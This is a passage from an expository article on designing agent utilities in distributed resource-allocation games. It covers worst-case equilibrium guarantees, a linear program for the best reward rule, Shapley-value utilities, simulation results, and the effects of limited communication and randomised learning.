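The reward can also keep agents together when they should separate. Suppose agent 1 can take only resource a, worth 1, and agent 2 can take either a or another resource worth 0.4. With f(2) = 1/2, agent 2 receives 0.5 by sharing a, so it stays there and welfare is 1 instead of 1.4. Under marginal contribution, it would move. The designer has to balance these two kinds of failure.

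### Finding the best f

Paccagnan and colleagues find the best balance with a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. To set it up, compare an equilibrium with the best profile, one resource at a time. Let p be the number of agents that use the resource only at the equilibrium, q the number that use it only in the best profile, and k the number that use it in both. The program chooses f(1), ..., f(n) and a number μ to make μ as small as possible, subject to

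w(q + k) + p f(p + k) - q f(p + k + 1) ≤ μ w(p + k)

for all whole numbers p, q and k, none negative, that add up to between 1 and n. The guarantee is then 1/μ.

The reason is short. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to the resources it would use in the best profile. When these comparisons are added up over all agents, each resource contributes v_r times

p f(p + k) - q f(p + k + 1),

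because p agents would leave it, q would join it and k would stay. The total cannot be negative. Multiplying the constraint by v_r and adding over all resources therefore shows that the best welfare is at most μ times the welfare at the equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues also prove that the bound is exact, by constructing a game that attains it.

For coverage with two agents, f(1) = 1 and the only open question is f(2). Most of the constraints hold easily. A resource that one agent uses at the equilibrium and the other uses in the best profile requires

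μ ≥ 2 - f(2),

which favours a large reward for sharing. A resource that both use at the equilibrium but only one uses in the best profile requires

μ ≥ 1 + f(2),

which favours a small one. The best compromise is f(2) = 1/2, with μ = 3/2 and a guarantee of 2/3.

No f can guarantee more than 2/3 for two agents, and a simple game reaches this limit. Agent 1 chooses between resource d and the pair e and g, and agent 2 chooses between e and the pair d and h. Resources d and e are worth 1 each, and g and h are worth 1/2 each. If agent 1 takes d and agent 2 takes e, each gets 1. An agent that switched alone would still get 1, with 1/2 from the shared resource and 1/2 from the other, so it has no reason to switch. If both switched, welfare would rise from 2 to 3.

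With more agents the guarantee falls, to 7/11, or about 0.636, for three and towards 1 - 1/e, or about 0.632, for very many. In that limit the best rule starts with f(1) = 1 and continues with

f(j + 1) = j f(j) - 1/(e - 1),

which gives about 0.418, 0.254 and 0.180 for two, three and four agents. Two agents sharing a resource worth 1 thus get about 0.84 between them. This would matter if they were dividing real revenue, but it has no cost when the utilities are only numbers in software.

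Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 - 1/e for every coverage problem, even with a central computer that knows everything. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, extend the comparison to any w that rises by less with each extra agent. They achieve a guarantee of 1 - c/e, where

c = 1 - [w(n) - w(n - 1)]/w(1)

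measures how far the last agent's contribution falls short of the first agent's. For coverage c is 1. If the last agent still adds half as much as the first, the guarantee is about 0.82. This also matches the best that fast central algorithms can guarantee for welfare functions of this general kind. The agents must still reach an equilibrium, which can take very long in some of these games but is quick if, for example, each may choose any five items from its own list.

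### How the designs perform in simulations

A guarantee only bounds performance in the worst game, so a designer also needs to know how the utilities perform in typical games. In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two of eleven targets. Each vehicle succeeded with probability 0.8, so a second vehicle on the same target still raised the chance of success. For each problem, they checked every profile to find the worst equilibrium and the highest welfare.

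| Utility | Guarantee | Lowest ratio in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best f from the linear program | 0.688 | 0.802 |

With the best f, fewer problems also fell below any given ratio up to 0.95. This was not guaranteed, because the linear program accounts only for the worst case.

In a larger test, 100 wireless stations each stored a few of 1,000 data items to serve nearby requests. With the best f for coverage, the stations met more requests than with equal share, both on average and in the worst cases. Stations that best-responded in turn took between five and six rounds on average to settle, and at most eleven in the case that Paccagnan and Marden examined most closely. The problem was too large to compute the best allocation, so they could compare the results only with the total number of requests.

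### Which utilities guarantee an equilibrium

In these problems, welfare at a resource depends only on how many agents choose it. If it also depends on which agents choose it, a reasonable utility can leave the game without an equilibrium. Suppose two sensors each watch one of two identical sites, and the weak sensor adds 1 to welfare wherever it goes while the strong one adds 3. When they watch the same site, equal share splits the total of 4 into 2 each, so the weak sensor gains by joining the strong one and the strong one gains by leaving. The weak sensor therefore follows the strong one between the sites forever. Marginal contribution always gives the weak sensor 1 and the strong one 3, so neither gains by moving.

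Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, study utilities that divide some amount at each resource between the agents there. They show that, for fixed welfare functions, only generalised weighted Shapley values guarantee an equilibrium without randomising for every possible set of resources and strategy sets. An ordinary Shapley value is the average increase in welfare when an agent arrives at a resource, if the agents arrive in random order. The generalised version lets some agents count for more than others, or gives some groups priority.

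The amount the agents divide need not be the actual welfare. This is why any f(j) is allowed when the agents are interchangeable, because the Shapley value is then an equal split, and f(j) is each agent's equal share of j f(j).

Shapley values can be slow to compute. For one of 20 agents on a resource, the Shapley value averages over 2^19, or about 524,000, possible groups of other agents. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show that the same utilities can be written as weighted marginal contributions to another function, each of which needs only two evaluations of that function. Finding the function may take a long calculation, but the designer has to do it only once.

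All these utilities produce potential games or close variants. A designer who wants an equilibrium in every game therefore has no reason to consider other utilities, although others may produce one in a particular game.

Budget balance, which requires the agents to divide exactly the actual welfare, restricts the designer more. In some problems, even the best equilibrium then has only half of the best attainable welfare. Marden reports in *Overcoming Limitations of Game-Theoretic Distributed Control* that no systematic method produces local, budget-balanced utilities that make the best profile an equilibrium. Companies that share a real bill may have to accept this loss, but a designer of machines can drop budget balance.

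### The worst equilibrium and the best one

Although its guarantee is only 1/2, marginal contribution always makes the best profile an equilibrium, because no agent can raise welfare by leaving it. Its price of stability, which is welfare at the best equilibrium divided by the best attainable welfare, is therefore always 1.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, prove that raising the guarantee at the worst equilibrium above 1/2 worsens the price of stability, as long as f never rises with the number of agents. To guarantee a fraction α of the optimum at the worst equilibrium, f(2) must be at least 2 - 1/α. But the price of stability is at most 1/(1 + f(2)), because an agent may stay on a shared resource when it should take a less valuable one that nobody covers. A guarantee of 0.6 therefore requires f(2) to be at least 1/3, which limits the price of stability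 to at most 0.75.

| f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) with very many agents | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (marginal contribution) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0.333, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 (best guarantee) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1, 0.500, 0.333, 0.250 (equal share) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The figures are guarantees over all coverage games, so a particular game may do better. Equal share is a poor choice by both measures when there are many agents, but with two agents it is the same as the best f.

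The learning rule determines which column matters. Agents that best-respond in turn can stop at any equilibrium, so the designer should look at the worst one. In log-linear learning, one randomly selected agent at a time chooses each of its options with a probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the option's utility and τ, the temperature, sets how often the agent picks an inferior option. With marginal-contribution utilities, the long-run share of time that the agents spend at a profile is proportional to e^(W/τ). In the first coverage example, a temperature of 0.2 would keep them at (b, a) about 98 per cent of the time. A lower temperature raises that share but can make the agents much slower to leave a poor equilibrium.

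More information can remove the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare two resources. The first is the most valuable resource that the agent could take and that no other agent covers. The second is the most valuable uncovered resource open to the agent or to any agent connected to it through a chain of overlapping choices. If the first is worth at least as much as the second, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses the f with the best guarantee.

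In the first example at (a, c), agent 2 learns that b is uncovered and that it cannot take b itself, so it crowds agent 1, which moves to b. In the example with a resource worth 0.4, agent 2 can take the best uncovered resource itself, so it uses marginal contribution and does not crowd agent 1. With this rule, the worst equilibrium of any coverage game achieves at least 1 - 1/e of the best welfare, and the best profile is always an equilibrium. However, the agents must pass on information about resources that some of them cannot use, and Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether less information would be enough.

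### Agents that see only some of the others

Crowding works only if the agent that should move can see that another agent has chosen the same resource. In the first coverage example, suppose agent 1 cannot see agent 2. With f(2) = 1/2, agent 2 still joins agent 1 on a, but agent 1 stays, so welfare remains at 1.

Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that this loss is unavoidable. If even one agent cannot see one other agent, no choice of utilities guarantees more than 1/2 for coverage, however many agents there are. For example, suppose the unseen agent can use only resource a, worth 1, while the other agent can choose between a and a resource worth 0.99. The other agent counts only itself on a, whatever f is, so it chooses a and welfare is 1 instead of 1.99.

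Further failures need not lower the guarantee. If at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal contribution still guarantees 1/2, so no other utility has a better guarantee. The guarantee falls when several agents are blind, meaning that they cannot see anyone, though the others can see them. With m blind agents out of n, and everyone else able to see everyone, marginal contribution guarantees 1/(1 + m), or 1/n if all are blind. Again, no other utility has a better guarantee. With three blind agents among ten, the guarantee is 1/4, because all three might choose the only resource that a fourth agent can use, while each leaves an almost equally valuable resource uncovered.

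The result is different when each extra agent on a resource adds at least as much as the one before. The best guarantee is then n/w(n), with w(1) set to 1, whatever the agents can see. Suppose each of n agents has a private resource worth 1 and could instead join a common one, also worth 1 to a single agent. If everyone is on a private resource, an agent that moved alone would gain nothing, so welfare stays at n, although it would be w(n) if they all moved. Seeing the others does not help, because nobody is on the common resource yet. The guarantee is 1/2 for two agents with w(2) = 4, and 1/10 for ten agents with w(10) = 100.

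Equal share achieves this guarantee if every agent can see every other agent. So does a simpler utility that Singh and Brown call communication-denied, which gives an agent the full value v_r of each resource it chooses, regardless of what other agents choose. Its guarantee is the same on any network, so communication failures don't lower it, but the guarantee may be very low to begin with.

For other welfare functions, Singh and Brown extend the linear program by grouping agents that see, and are seen by, the same agents. Two groups of five agents require 2,704 constraints. In their calculations for welfare functions between coverage and simple addition, the f designed for full information stayed close to the best possible guarantee even after some agents became blind, though they did not prove that this always holds.

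The guarantees cover only games that have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and there may be none when agents see only some of the others. Suppose three agents each choose between two resources worth 1, using marginal contribution. Agent 1 sees only agent 2, agent 2 sees only agent 3, and agent 3 sees only agent 1. Each wants to avoid the agent it sees, but with three agents and two resources at least one always fails, so they never settle. In every pair, at least one agent sees the other, so the guarantee of 1/2 would apply if there were an equilibrium. Once the agents have spread out, the cycle keeps both resources covered and loses no welfare, but this does not follow from the guarantee. An equilibrium always exists when each agent sees either all the others or none of them.

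Randomness can partly protect agents that lose all contact. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, analyse log-linear learning with marginal contribution when each agent takes one resource. For any given game, they prove that some temperature keeps average welfare close to the best while communication works and above zero, though perhaps only slightly, if every agent loses communication. In a simulated game with 100 agents, a temperature of about 0.1 reduced welfare by 3 per cent of the best in normal conditions and improved the result under total communication failure by 10 per cent. But if agents have enough nearly worthless options, they mostly pick those when choosing at random. Hill and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method of setting the temperature can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best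 welfare across all games.

### When to prefer this to a common rule

Designed utilities suit problems with discrete choices, such as which areas to watch or which files to store. Gradient and price procedures for distributed optimisation need quantities that can change by small amounts, and they reach the best solution only if the problem has a suitable mathematical form, such as convexity. Many discrete problems are too hard for even a central computer to solve exactly, so guaranteeing 63 per cent of the best possible value from local information is a good result.

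Separate utilities also make the system easier to change. Chandan and colleagues (2021) point out that a designer can choose the utilities and the learning rule independently, so an engineer can replace a slow learning rule with a faster one and keep the guarantee, as long as the new rule also leads to an equilibrium. The 2019 paper extends the guarantees to correlated equilibria and to a broader kind that many simple learning rules approach on average, so the agents do not have to settle on one profile.

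A common rule is better if the variables are continuous, total welfare is concave and the agents can exchange the necessary messages. Averaging or pricing can then find the best solution, so there is no reason to accept a solution with only a fraction of its welfare. On the shared link, for example, marginal contribution has the same gradient as total welfare, so using it as each device's utility would only restate the common rule.

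Neither approach works against owners who can edit the software, since they can change f as easily as a common rule.
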